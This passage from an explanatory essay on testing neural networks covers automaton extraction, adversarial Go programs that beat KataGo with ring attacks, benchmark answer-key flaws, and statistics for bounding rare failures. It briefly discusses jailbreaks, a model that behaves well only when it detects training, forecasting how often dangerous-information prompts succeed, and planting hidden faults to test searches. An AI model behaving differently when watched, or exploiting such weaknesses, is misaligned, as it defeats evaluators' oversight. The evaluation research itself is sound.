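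The bracket network's perfect score was on its training data. Three other networks scored 100 per cent on both their training data and a separate test set of 2,000 strings, and the method still found short failing inputs for all of them. One, trained to recognise simple email addresses, accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Another, trained to recognise simple lists in square brackets, accepted some with no closing bracket. On the email network, 400 seconds of random sampling found no counterexample beyond the one Weiss and colleagues had supplied.

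The remaining network was supposed to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed exactly the right automaton for this language. The search continued, and after another 85 seconds it found that the network wrongly accepted "aca11". This run suggests why the method works well. L* looks for the smallest automaton that fits the network's answers so far, which may well be the intended rule if the network has almost learned it. The method then looks specifically for inputs where the network departs from that rule.

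The method needs access to the network's internal state, and it suits only tasks that a fairly small automaton can describe, at least approximately. When a network's behaviour is more complicated, L* builds larger and larger automata until time runs out. Even if the two automata end up agreeing, that doesn't prove that either matches the network on every string.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

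In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. Nobody knows the best move in every position, but the result of the game can serve as an oracle. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, used it to search for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a procedure that looks ahead through possible continuations, and the number of visits per move measures how much it looks ahead. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

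Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could learn to exploit KataGo's mistakes instead of preparing for good play. A randomly initialised adversary would have lost almost every game against the full program, so it would have learned little about how to improve. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against early versions of KataGo that did not look ahead, and switched to a stronger opponent whenever it was winning often enough, so that it could improve in small steps.

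Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. They then prevented KataGo from passing in such positions, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A new adversary trained against the protected version of KataGo found a much more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. This adversary won 97.3 per cent of its games against the unprotected KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million visits. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

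The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it isn't winning by playing good Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90 per cent of games without a computer's help.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to include ring positions in its training. The original adversary gradually stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against versions that had trained on ring positions. It learned to use a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of its games against the May 2023 version at 4,096 visits.

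Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. First, they trained KataGo for nine rounds, each against the latest adversary, and then trained a new adversary against the result. Second, they trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's network processes the board mainly through small neighbourhoods, which might have made it hard to recognise a large ring. The table shows how often adversaries won with ring attacks after training against each program or a closely related version. The December 2023 figure for 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary.

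| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, not hardened | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, not hardened | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, hardened | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hardened | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hardened | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, hardened | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of hardening | 65,536 | 42% |
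| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The vision transformer's losses make it unlikely that KataGo's network type is the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training may be the cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never need to judge such rings correctly. They also found a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo, which would give away two stones for no benefit. An adversary that exploited this won 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo looked further ahead.

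Hardening made attacks more difficult. Another adversary beat the nine-round version in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. These results date from 2024, and later versions of KataGo may be harder to beat. Still, every program that Tseng and colleagues attacked lost to some newly trained adversary, often one trained with far less computing power than the program. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games used less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the nine-round version.

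The result of such a search depends heavily on whether the adversary can adapt to the program it attacks. If Wang and colleagues had only replayed their original adversary against the May 2023 version of KataGo at 32 visits, they would have seen KataGo win 50 games in a row and found no sign of the weakness.

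## What does a failure show?

When a model fails a held-out test, or a search turns up inputs that it gets wrong, people often conclude that it has not learned the rule. In one sense they are right, because a single wrong answer within the stated limits refutes claim 3, that the model is correct on every input. But they usually mean something stronger, namely that the model learned some other rule, or none. This stronger conclusion needs four premises:

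1. The expected answer was right.
2. The training data, together with any instructions in the prompt, determined that answer.
3. The error arose in the model's computation, and not from a limit on its output.
4. A model that had learned the rule would not make errors of this kind.

### Mistakes in the answer key

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size can be varied. In one of them, River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and room for three people in the boat, the puzzle has no solution. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that the study had included these impossible puzzles and counted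 them all as failures, so a model would have scored zero even for correctly replying that the puzzle was impossible.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles from a later version. They replied that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in only 11 crossings. The mistake therefore invalidates only part of their evidence.

An answer key can also be too narrow. In COGS, the right answer for a sentence such as "Noah baked a pie" is a logical formula:

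bake.agent(x_1, Noah) AND bake.theme(x_1, x_3) AND pie(x_3)

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero, so x_1 stands for the baking and x_3 for the pie. The formula would mean the same if it called the pie x_7 throughout, but an answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected formula exactly. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) tested how much such details matter by deleting every "x" and underscore, which carry no information, and training new networks on the shortened formulas. On sentences that used a name as an object, a Transformer's score rose from 74 to 92 per cent if the name had occurred only as a subject in training, and from 62 to 81 per cent if it had occurred only on its own.

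Wu and colleagues suspect that the original networks had learned to predict an "x" where a name belonged. In the training formulas, "x" comes after a comma 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most common name, does so only 4,279 times.

Changing the format can also make a test too easy. In 2022, Qiu and colleagues published a version of COGS without variables, and models scored much better on it. But Wu and colleagues point out that its formula for "A zebra needs to walk" means that a zebra needs some zebra, not necessarily itself, to walk. A network could therefore get full marks without representing who is supposed to walk.

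### Answers that the training data leave open

In one COGS test, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" are only objects in the training data but are subjects in the test sentences. Networks trained from scratch score about 0 per cent. Wu and colleagues doubt that this test is fair as Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues define the term. Languages often treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner could reasonably infer that these phrases are never subjects.

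The variable numbers seem to support that wrong inference. Objects come late in a sentence, so the phrases always have fairly high numbers in training, but they must have low ones in the test. Wu and colleagues changed the training sentences in several ways to separate this problem from the grammatical one.

| Change to some training sentences | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
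| Move the object to the front | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| Move the object and insert "um" at random | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| Add phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship", with a new symbol in the formula | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| Add the same phrases, with the symbol already used for "on the plate" | 88.7% | 82.7% |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than Wu and colleagues' claim that the numbering is the main cause of the failure. Moving objects and inserting "um" mainly changes the positions and numbers, and neither network got much above 20 per cent after these changes. The much larger gains came from adding phrases like "a leaf painting the spaceship", which occur both as subjects and as objects. But these phrases also give the network the missing evidence that a subject can have a modifier.

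The numbering better explains the failures on nested clauses. Training includes sentences such as "Noah knew that Emma said that the cat painted", with up to two levels of nesting, and the test sentences have between 3 and 12. The longer sentences need variable numbers that never occur in training, so a network can't learn to use them. Wu and colleagues joined existing training sentences to make longer ones that were not more deeply nested, and added these to the training set. Networks trained on the expanded set did far better on deep nesting than any previously published system.

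Wu and colleagues then built a revised test, ReCOGS, that accepts any consistent choice of variable numbers. Networks still scored nearly 100 per cent on the in-distribution test. On sentences whose subject was a phrase like "the cake on the plate", the Transformer averaged 4.5 per cent and the recurrent network 13.4 per cent. ReCOGS also assigns the variable numbers at random, which adds a new difficulty, but the low scores suggest that the original failure was not only due to format.

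### Stopping too early

A network can predict each next step correctly and still end its answer at the wrong point. On SCAN's length split, Lake and Baroni's networks did much better when given the correct output length, and Newman and colleagues found the same in 2020. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) reports that Newman's networks scored 0 per cent on the original split, 53 per cent when given the length, and 58 per cent when they had also never been trained to end an answer.

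Csordás and colleagues traced the problem in Transformers to how the networks represent position. Their ordinary Transformers number positions from the start of the sequence, so a network can learn that answers end by position 22. Other versions instead represent how far apart two words are. When training included answers of up to 26 actions, the best of these versions got every longer answer right without being told the length.

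With the original limit of 22 actions, the model got only 20 per cent of the test commands right. However, 80 per cent of those commands need combinations that never appear in training, so many of the remaining errors may have little to do with length.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) examined stopping in a simpler task, counting. Given 2 and 5, a network should write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then a marker that ends the answer. It has to start at the first number, add one each time and stop after the second. To test these abilities separately, the researchers gave trained networks random numbers in place of a correct count and checked what they wrote next.

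The networks nearly always started with the right number and added one to whatever number came last. They were less reliable at stopping. Those trained only on short counts often failed to stop after the second number in a long sequence, and some stopped too early even at lengths in their training data. Zhou and colleagues conclude that stopping too early probably explains the failures on longer counts. They tested only one network for each training length and chose networks that generalised well, so the results may not be typical.

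Some of these failures are failures to learn part of the rule, not just limits on output. In the counting task, the rule includes stopping after the second number. Similarly, telling a network how many actions a SCAN command requires gives it part of the answer. These experiments show which part of the rule a network has failed to learn, and that it may have learned the rest.

### Output limits in the Tower of Hanoi

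Shojaee and colleagues also used the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and the shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The models began to fail badly at 7 or 8 disks. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

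Lawsen, who wrote his reply mostly with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, objected that some of the answers were too long for the models to write. He estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, and several of the models could write at most 64,000 tokens. A 12-disk solution has 4,095 moves and fits within this limit, but a 13-disk solution has 8,191 moves and needs about 82,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues later removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks.

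This can't explain the failures at 8 disks, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before they ran out of tokens, but suggests that they stopped on purpose. In a replication he cites, a model wrote that it would leave out the rest "to avoid making this too long". However, a list cut short on purpose should be correct up to the point where it stops. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error typically came around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with 10 disks.

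Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues respond that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data. When they put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of disks. The same happened with another puzzle, Checker Jumping, whose solution is probably less familiar.

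Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may be able to state a procedure that it can't reliably carry out. The failures at 8 disks are good evidence that these models could not carry out the procedure for long in text, but weak evidence that they did not know it. The models date from early 2025 or before, so we can't infer much about current systems from the point at which these failed.

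### Errors by a system that has the rule

Even a system that follows the right procedure may slip occasionally. If it has the same small chance s of an error at every step, its chance of completing n steps correctly is

(1 − s)ⁿ

Lawsen gives the example of an answer with 10,000 tokens. A model that gets each token right with probability 99.99 per cent would produce a perfect answer only about 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it would almost never do so. We may therefore expect a system to fail on a long problem even if it has learned the rule.

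We can also use the formula to check whether occasional slips explain a particular failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks almost every time. If it succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and its chance of a slip at each move stayed the same, it should have solved about 66 per cent of puzzles with 8 disks, but its accuracy there was close to zero. It also made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with 10 disks. Slips at a constant rate can't explain either result, though the rate might rise as the puzzle grows.

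In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the perception psychologist Chaz Firestone argued more broadly that people and machines often face different limits, so a difference in their behaviour need not reflect a difference in what they know. For example, a tiny change to an image may make a machine mislabel it without affecting people. This may partly be because human eyes aren't sharp enough to register the change.

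Firestone recommended giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. In one experiment that gave people machine limits, he and Zhenglong Zhou showed them meaningless images that machines had confidently labelled as objects. Machines have to choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas people can normally say that they see only a pattern. When people had to guess which label a machine had chosen, they did better than chance. This suggests that some of the apparent difference between people and machines came from how researchers had posed the question.

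For a matched comparison on the Tower of Hanoi, researchers would ask people who know the method to list 255 moves under similar conditions. If people also went wrong around move 40, the models' errors would be poor evidence that the models lack the rule. If people nearly always finished correctly, the evidence would be much stronger.

One objection to Firestone's approach is that anyone can excuse any error by appealing to hidden competence. Developmental psychologists face a similar difficulty. Vegner and colleagues recount that these psychologists have disagreed for decades about when infants understand that hidden objects continue to exist, because an infant who fails a test may simply be distracted or uninterested. Vegner and colleagues note that a network that fails a sound test may likewise lack systematic representations, or it may have them while another part of the system prevents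 it from using them.

An excuse for a failure is worth taking seriously if it identifies a specific limit and predicts that removing the limit will remove the failure. The excuse that networks are bad at deciding when to stop partly passes this test, since telling networks tested on SCAN how long the output should be raised their scores from 0 to 53 per cent. Another excuse, for the Tower of Hanoi failures, is that models pick each token partly at random. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from one model, DeepSeek-R1, it solved none of the 8-disk puzzles, compared with 18 per cent before. An excuse that makes no such prediction gives us no reason to think that the model has learned the rule.

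### One model, a training recipe or an architecture

Even when all four premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the model that failed. Researchers often want to draw conclusions about the training recipe (the architecture, data and settings that produced the model) or about the architecture alone. Small changes to the settings can show how much broader these conclusions are.

Kim and Linzen reported that a Transformer scored 35 per cent on COGS. They used early stopping, which ends training when the score on a separate set of in-distribution examples stops improving. Csordás and colleagues found that networks soon did almost perfectly on those examples but kept improving on the generalisation examples for much longer. Turning off early stopping raised the score to 65 per cent. A few other changes, such as giving word positions less weight relative to the words themselves, then raised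 it to 81 per cent. With the original settings, changing only the random seed from 1 to 2 lowered the score to 2.5 per cent.

They also retrained the Transformer used in Hupkes and colleagues' tests. Training it about nine times as long raised its score from 72 to 87 per cent on the systematicity test and from 50 to 65 per cent on the productivity test. With a modified architecture, the scores rose to 96 and 85 per cent. The original failures were therefore largely due to the model's architecture and how long it was trained.

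Better settings did not help everywhere. Csordás and colleagues tried four kinds of Transformer on the CFQ splits with high compound divergence, and all four averaged about 20 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in earlier work. They reached 81 per cent on COGS, but Wu and colleagues report that this includes 0 per cent on all three structural tests. A failure that persists through many changes of settings is better evidence about the architecture, although an untried change may still remove it.

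Around 2000, Gary Marcus and colleagues argued that common kinds of neural network could not learn to recognise whether two items are the same if the items had not occurred in training. Decades later, Geiger and colleagues agreed that the networks had failed, but attributed this to how the researchers had represented the items. In the simplest case, each item had its own input unit. A new item's unit had always been at zero during training, so training could not adjust its connections. When Geiger and colleagues instead represented each item by a list of random numbers, standard networks learned to recognise sameness in new items.

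Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in addition. Their Transformers did no better than chance on sums with at least five more digits than any in training. They then put a letter in front of each digit to mark its column and had the networks write the answer from right to left, so that 54 + 37 became "a5b4+a3b7" with the answer "b1a9". Once training included sums of more than 40 digits, most of the networks added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry had to pass through every column. The letters make the task easier, because the network no longer has to find matching columns by itself. But the result shows that ordinary Transformers can learn to add numbers longer than those in training.

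A claim that an architecture cannot follow a rule needs a mathematical argument. For example, Zhou and colleagues note that a Transformer cannot choose the next token correctly at every input length if the number of steps required grows with the cube of the length. A correct solution written by hand would show that an architecture can follow a rule, even if ordinary training never finds the right parameters. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* uses a version of RASP, a programming language whose programs can be turned into the parameters of a Transformer. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) applies this approach to a version of ReCOGS.

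### Patterns of failure

A single wrong answer rarely shows which premise is false or what the model has learned instead, but a collection of failures can show more. If the errors are isolated slips, they should be scattered among inputs of similar difficulty, become more common as the number of steps grows, and often disappear when the model tries again. A model that follows the right procedure imperfectly could make such errors, though they still matter to anyone who needs reliable answers.

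Failures that begin at a clear boundary need a different explanation, especially if the boundary depends on the training data. Csordás and colleagues found such failures in ordinary Transformers trained on SCAN. A network trained on answers of up to 26 actions got 29 per cent of the longer answers right. A network trained on answers of up to 40 actions got none of the longer ones right, even though its training included many of the lengths that had caused trouble before. If the difficulty were length itself, training on answers of up to 40 actions should have helped with the few remaining lengths. The network seems instead to have learned where training answers end.

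A model may fail on inputs above its training range because of an output limit or because it learned a rule that covers only the practised cases. Testers can distinguish these explanations by also trying inputs below the range, as Goodale and Mascarenhas did when they asked a network to repeat a colour just once.

Retraining a model on its failures gives further evidence of what it has learned. In the Neural GPU experiments by Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, training on long carries helped only with carries up to about the lengths trained on. Zhou and colleagues had more success with Transformers that wrote the answer from left to right. These at first failed on carries longer than those in training, but when long carries were made much more common in the training data, the networks learned to handle even longer ones. The added examples seem to have stopped the Transformers from relying on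 a shortcut, whereas the Neural GPUs learned to handle the added cases without learning the general rule.

Sometimes retraining fixes the known failures but the model then fails on different inputs. KataGo, for example, learned to resist the original ring attack and then lost to a slightly different one. Retraining probably corrected particular positions and left the underlying weakness in place. But retraining can also damage abilities a model already had. To tell which happened, testers can give the new failing inputs to the old model. If it fails on them too, the weakness was probably there before retraining. Otherwise, retraining probably introduced it.

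## What does a search that finds nothing show?

When a tester finds no failing input, the model may have none, or the tester may have missed them. How confidently we can rule out a miss depends on how the tester chose the inputs. Random testing finds rare failures slowly, but when it finds none, we can calculate how common failures could plausibly be among inputs drawn the same way.

### The rule of three

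Suppose a model gives wrong answers on a proportion p of the inputs from some source. A tester draws n inputs from that source, independently of one another. The chance that the model gets them all right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. To find the value of p at which the chance falls to 5 per cent, we solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent draws produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. This means that if the rate were 3/n or higher, a test of this size would find a failure at least 95 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below 3/n, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before the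 test.

For n = 10,000, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000 uses. That may be good enough for a model that people use a few hundred times, but over a billion uses it allows 300,000 failures. The adder that loses long carries fails on about one random ten-digit sum in 44,000. It would have about an 80 per cent chance of getting all 10,000 sums right, but would make roughly 23,000 mistakes in a billion. To bring the bound down to one failure in a billion uses, a tester would need three billion draws.

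The draws also have to be independent. Ten thousand prompts that paraphrase the same hundred questions are worth far fewer than 10,000 draws.

The bound applies only to inputs from the source the tester used. Suppose an accountant adds the amount a client has paid to the amount still owed, to check that they make up a round total. One such sum is 1,274,918,355 + 3,725,081,645 = 5,000,000,000, in which a carry passes through eight columns in a row. The adder would fail on nearly every sum of this kind, however well it did on random ones.

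If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test, so the bound becomes 3k/n. With 10,000 draws without a failure and k = 100, that is 3 per cent. Once k exceeds about 3,300, the bound is above 100 per cent and the test rules out nothing. People can also change the inputs deliberately. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They also consider a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training. Random tests that contain such signs would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

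### Why a directed search gives no such bound

We can't apply the rule of three to the number of attempts in a directed search, because the inputs don't come from the same distribution as users' inputs, and each may depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, a genetic algorithm could try a million variations on four starting functions, and we might learn almost nothing from the last 900,000.

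A search that finds no failures with one adversary can mislead about how a model would do against another. A hardened version of the Go program KataGo won all 50 of its games against the original adversary, so by the rule of three its rate of losing to that adversary is below about 6 per cent. After the adversary was retrained, it won 47 per cent of its games against the hardened version.

Automatic searches that try to maximise the chance of a bad output have similar gaps. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a search can miss a behaviour because it covers the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before it reaches the worst input. It can also find failures so rare that they would never come up in practice, so even a successful search doesn't give a failure rate.

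### Counting behaviours that occur only once

Software engineers have the same problem with fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to other software and watch for crashes. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) proposed borrowing a solution from ecologists, who estimate how many insect species a rainforest survey missed. Each test input corresponds to one insect, and its species is the kind of behaviour it produces, such as the path it takes through the program's code and whether the program crashes.

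The estimate uses the species that have turned up exactly once. If there are f₁ of these after n inputs, the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is about

U = f₁ / n

This is the Good–Turing estimator. It works because any of the n inputs could have come last, and the last input is a discovery only if no other input belongs to its species. This is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

Böhme ran a fuzzer, AFL, on a JPEG-decoding library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so U was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had tried 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and U was below 1 in a million. An undiscovered crash would belong to a new species, so U is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one.

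If those inputs had been independent draws, the rule of three would have given an even lower bound on the chance of a crash, about 1 in 40 million, so the Good–Turing estimate doesn't tighten that bound. It is useful because it shows whether the fuzzer is still finding new behaviour, which a count of zero crashes can't do.

To measure accuracy, Böhme ran AFL on six programs, ten times each, for 100 hours per run. He reports fairly low bias, which shrank as the runs went on. Single estimates can still be far off. A related formula, which also counts the paths seen exactly twice, estimates how many paths the fuzzer could ever reach. In the JPEG example, it gave about 6,370 after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24 hours. The fuzzer had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the second estimate was too low and the first was probably too high.

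These methods assume that the chance of generating each species stays the same. AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps inputs that reach new code and makes new inputs from them. Ten minutes into the JPEG run, an extrapolation predicted that the share of the code's statements covered would rise from 70.5 to 71.7 per cent in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3 per cent. The estimates also cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

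*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) tests the same estimator on simulated sets of bugs, where the true chance of meeting an undiscovered bug is known. On average, the estimate was never below that chance. It was sometimes too high, since it could stay above zero after every bug had been found.

For a neural network, the tester also has to decide what counts as a species. An ordinary program takes different paths for different inputs, but many networks perform the same operations on all of them. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reviews several ways to measure how much of a network's behaviour a set of tests has covered. A poor choice of species can make the estimate of undiscovered behaviour worthless. Suppose a tester sorts 10,000 random ten-digit sums by how far their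 longest carry travels. About 30 should have one that passes through three columns, and two or three should have one that passes through four, which strongly suggests that longer carries exist. If the tester instead sorts the sums by whether the answer has ten digits or eleven, both kinds will occur thousands of times and the estimate will be zero, although the adder still loses long carries.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

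Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer on one try may get a harmful one on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a prompt gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They measure it for every prompt in a small test set and use the highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

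ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistical study of the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores will often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the scores lie on a straight line, each further tenfold increase in prompts also reduces it by a quarter, to 2.25 and then 1.69. One prompt in 10,000 should therefore have an elicitation probability of at least 0.6 per cent, and one in 100,000 at least 2 per cent. A developer with access to the model's probabilities could make this forecast from 1,000 prompts without having seen any harmful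 answers.

Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts designed to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test set sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by a lot. The forecast was too low, the more dangerous kind of error, 34 per cent of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more often than not 75 per cent of the time.

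A model can also be risky when each prompt is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as later ones and that the test set is large enough to show the pattern among the extremes. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that forecasts tend to be too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of input that occurs in use. For example, the adder's scores on ordinary sums could lie on a perfect line without showing what happens when a carry has to pass through five columns.

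*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen prompts, but its 7,725 prompts were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries. Unless the researchers kept all the paraphrases of a query together when they divided the prompts, many of the unseen prompts were paraphrases of prompts in the test set.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating probabilities that are far too small to measure by random sampling with the same number of model runs. They took three small Transformers, with one, two and four layers, and defined eight sources of random text, such as strings of Spanish words. For each model and source, they tried to estimate how often the model would choose a particular token as the next one. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. They used about 4.3 billion samples to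 find the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the target token, then use importance sampling to estimate how often inputs from the original source would produce it. If p(x) is the probability of input x in the original source and q(x) is its probability in the search, each input that produces the target counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. For example, if a search draws sums with long carries 1,000 times as often as the original source does, each failure on such a sum counts as a thousandth of a failure. This works only if the searcher knows both probabilities and the search has some chance of drawing every input that produces the target.

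Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, doesn't need to find any such input. It records the network's internal state just before the output for about 65,000 random inputs and splits each state into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial states, and counts how many would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, but Wu and Hilton chose them to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

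The table shows each method's typical error as a factor, calculated from the average squared errors that Wu and Hilton report. A value of 5 means that estimates were typically about five times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Recombined internal states | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Search that adjusts each position in the text separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
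| Search that changes one token at a time in a random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

These figures make the methods look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. They needed an adjustment of some kind because many of the raw estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody could fit this formula in practice. When they scored the raw estimates on the same models, those from the two searches were often zero for the rarest tokens. The estimates from the recombined states were never zero but were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

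Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method that reaches a rare event in stages. For instance, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine stages, each with a probability of one in ten. The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, recombining states scored better than the new method.

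When a search finds nothing, an estimate of zero based on that search adds no information. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. Any search would fail, but we can easily estimate how often each output occurs by treating the outputs as random. Methods that use the model's internal state might therefore succeed where searches can't. Researchers have tested these methods only on single tokens in very small models.

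### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has proposed that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed an error in the claim had there been one. She calls such a test severe. By this standard, a search that finds nothing supports the claim that a model has no failures of some kind only to the extent that the search was likely to find such a failure if one existed.

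We can put this in terms of the likelihood ratio. Let d be the chance that the search finds a failing input if the model has a fault of a certain kind. A search that finds nothing is certain if the model has no failing inputs and has probability 1 − d if it has the fault. The fruitless search therefore multiplies the odds against the fault by

1 / (1 − d)

The odds rise by a factor of 20 if d is 95 per cent, but by a factor of only 1.25 if d is 20 per cent.

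The rule of three fits this standard, because 3/n is the failure rate that n random draws have a 95 per cent chance of detecting. But a test is severe only with respect to a particular fault. Ten thousand random sums have only about a 20 per cent chance of exposing the adder that loses long carries, while the single sum 9,999,999,999 + 1 is certain to expose it. That sum would not expose an adder that fails only when a 7 is above an 8.

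Repeating a search may not make it a more severe test. If a search misses 40 per cent of faults by chance, two independent runs would together miss only 16 per cent. But if it misses them because it never tries the right kind of input, a hundred runs would miss the same 40 per cent.

### Measuring severity with planted faults

Nobody can calculate d for a complicated search, but testers can measure it on models with known faults. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing. They make small changes to a program and check whether their tests detect them. Huang and colleagues include a version for neural networks in their survey.

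One team could train 20 copies of a language model to give wrong answers, each on a different secret kind of input, and leave some other copies unchanged. They would check that each fault is present and measure how often it occurs, since a fault that affects one input in a hundred is much easier to find than one that affects one in a million. A second team would then run its usual search on all the copies, with its usual time and budget, without knowing which had planted faults. If it found 12 of the 20, the estimate of d would be 60 per cent, and a fruitless search would multiply the odds by 2.5. Even if it found all 20, it could still miss up to about 15 per cent of such faults, by the rule of three.

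A search that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones. People can plant only faults they can think of, and a search team is likely to think of the same ones. Training a model to fail on a chosen phrase may also produce an unusually sharp change in its behaviour, or raise the probability of a wrong answer on similar inputs. Either would help a search find the fault, and natural faults may lack these signs. Developers have usually fixed the most easily found failures before the final search, so the remaining faults are likely to be harder to find than newly planted ones.

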